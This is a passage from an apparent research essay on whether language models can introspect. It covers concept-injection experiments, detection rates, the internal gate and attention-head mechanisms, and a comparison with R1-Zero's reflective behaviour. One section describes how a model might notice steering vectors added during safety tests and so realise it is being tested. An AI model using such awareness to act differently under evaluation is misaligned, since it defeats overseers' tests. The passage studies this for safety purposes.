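| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
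| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers used only the 300 concepts on which each model had done best, so typical rates would be lower. Accuracy was low when they put the concept word into the text instead of injecting it. This suggests that the models were not just detecting odd words, but one word in a list is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed.

### The mechanism behind the reports

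Researchers know much more about how these models work internally than about how R1-Zero does. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found features they call gates, which push the model towards answering "no" when there is no injection. Many earlier features respond to different injections and suppress the gates. Returning the main gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' altered activity into an undisturbed model made it report an injection in up to 25 per cent of trials. The pattern was much weaker in the base model.

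This includes both an intervention and a comparison with an earlier version of the same model, which together are good evidence that training reorganised part of Gemma. But the new organisation is not compact. Even 4,500 features accounted for only 62 per cent of the variation in how often the model detected different concepts. The case for emergence is therefore incomplete by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, who look for a short description.

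Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much in the original test, but Zou and colleagues found a different mechanism for their position test. In each model, 32 attention heads influenced whether it reported a position, and one or two later heads influenced which position it reported. The researchers copied the output of the 32 heads from a run with an injection at one position, and the output of the later heads from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the later heads' run in 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the position from the other run in only 3 to 5 per cent.

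There may therefore be several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to inspect internal states. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests the same. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident, but was more likely to say it was intentional if Lindsey had injected the word's concept beforehand. This effect was strongest when the concept was injected at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts.

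### Whether the model represents its own state

Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports are not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside a network passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the network's internal state, but the program need not represent that state as altered. They ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's ordinary processing.

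Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the injected concept. That is reasonable if introspection is defined modestly. Human introspection may not be very different. Lederman and Mahowald point to an influential psychological theory that people notice something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

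The modest definition still leaves the content of the state unclear. If it represents "someone has altered my activations", the reports that followed the obsessive prompts were false. If it represents "something is unusual", the model was right but chose the wrong words. The experiments do not show which of these the state represents, so the claim of cognitive significance remains open. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from these results.

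### When to act on a model's report

A model's denial that anyone has altered it is weak evidence. Suppose someone has altered half of a group of models, and the altered models report an alteration 20 per cent of the time, while the unaltered ones do so 1 per cent of the time. A report then raises the probability of an alteration from 50 to 95 per cent, but a denial lowers it only to 45 per cent. Developers should not rely on such denials to show that a model is safe.

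They have more reason to guard against the ability. Some researchers propose adding vectors to a model's activations during safety tests, to stop it from acting on a suspicion that it is being tested. If the model can notice the vectors, it might realize that it is being tested. The reported rates also probably underestimate what models can do. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, with false alarms in 7.3 per cent of trials. Testers should check whether a model notices the vectors they add, even if they doubt that it introspects, because the check takes little effort.

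| Question | Verdict on introspective reports | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| What is it new relative to? | Base models, which could not tell injections from their absence | A base model that succeeds with a better prompt |
| What is the score evidence of? | Noticing something unusual, but not reliably identifying its source or content | Models that can tell injections from strange prompts |
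| Has the inside reorganised? | Partly in Gemma; not known for Claude | A comparison of Claude before and after the relevant training |
| Does a structure do the work? | Yes, in part, for narrow tests on open models | Failure of the same interventions in other models or with other prompts |
| Does it represent anything? | Not known | A state that responds to injections but not to other oddities |
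| What follows for decisions? | Don't rely on denials; check whether models notice altered activations | High accuracy on states that arise naturally |

### Where one claim passes and the other fails

Base models already reflected on their answers, so R1-Zero's aha moment fails the novelty test. The introspection claim passes because base models could not reliably detect injections, and it also has evidence from interventions, which the R1-Zero claim lacks. R1-Zero has the stronger practical result, since its large gain in mathematics did not depend on an artificial laboratory setup.

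The evidence about mechanisms differs partly because the experiments were designed differently. Lindsey knew which trials contained an injection, so could count both successes and false alarms. Researchers studying R1-Zero have mostly had to infer from its words when it recognised a mistake. They could use a similar method to Lindsey's by inserting an error into a correct piece of R1-Zero's reasoning and letting the model continue. If it stopped to reconsider much more often after the error than after a harmless change of the same length, "wait" would be evidence that it had detected something wrong. DeepSeek has published the model, so outside researchers could run this test and repeat it on the base model.
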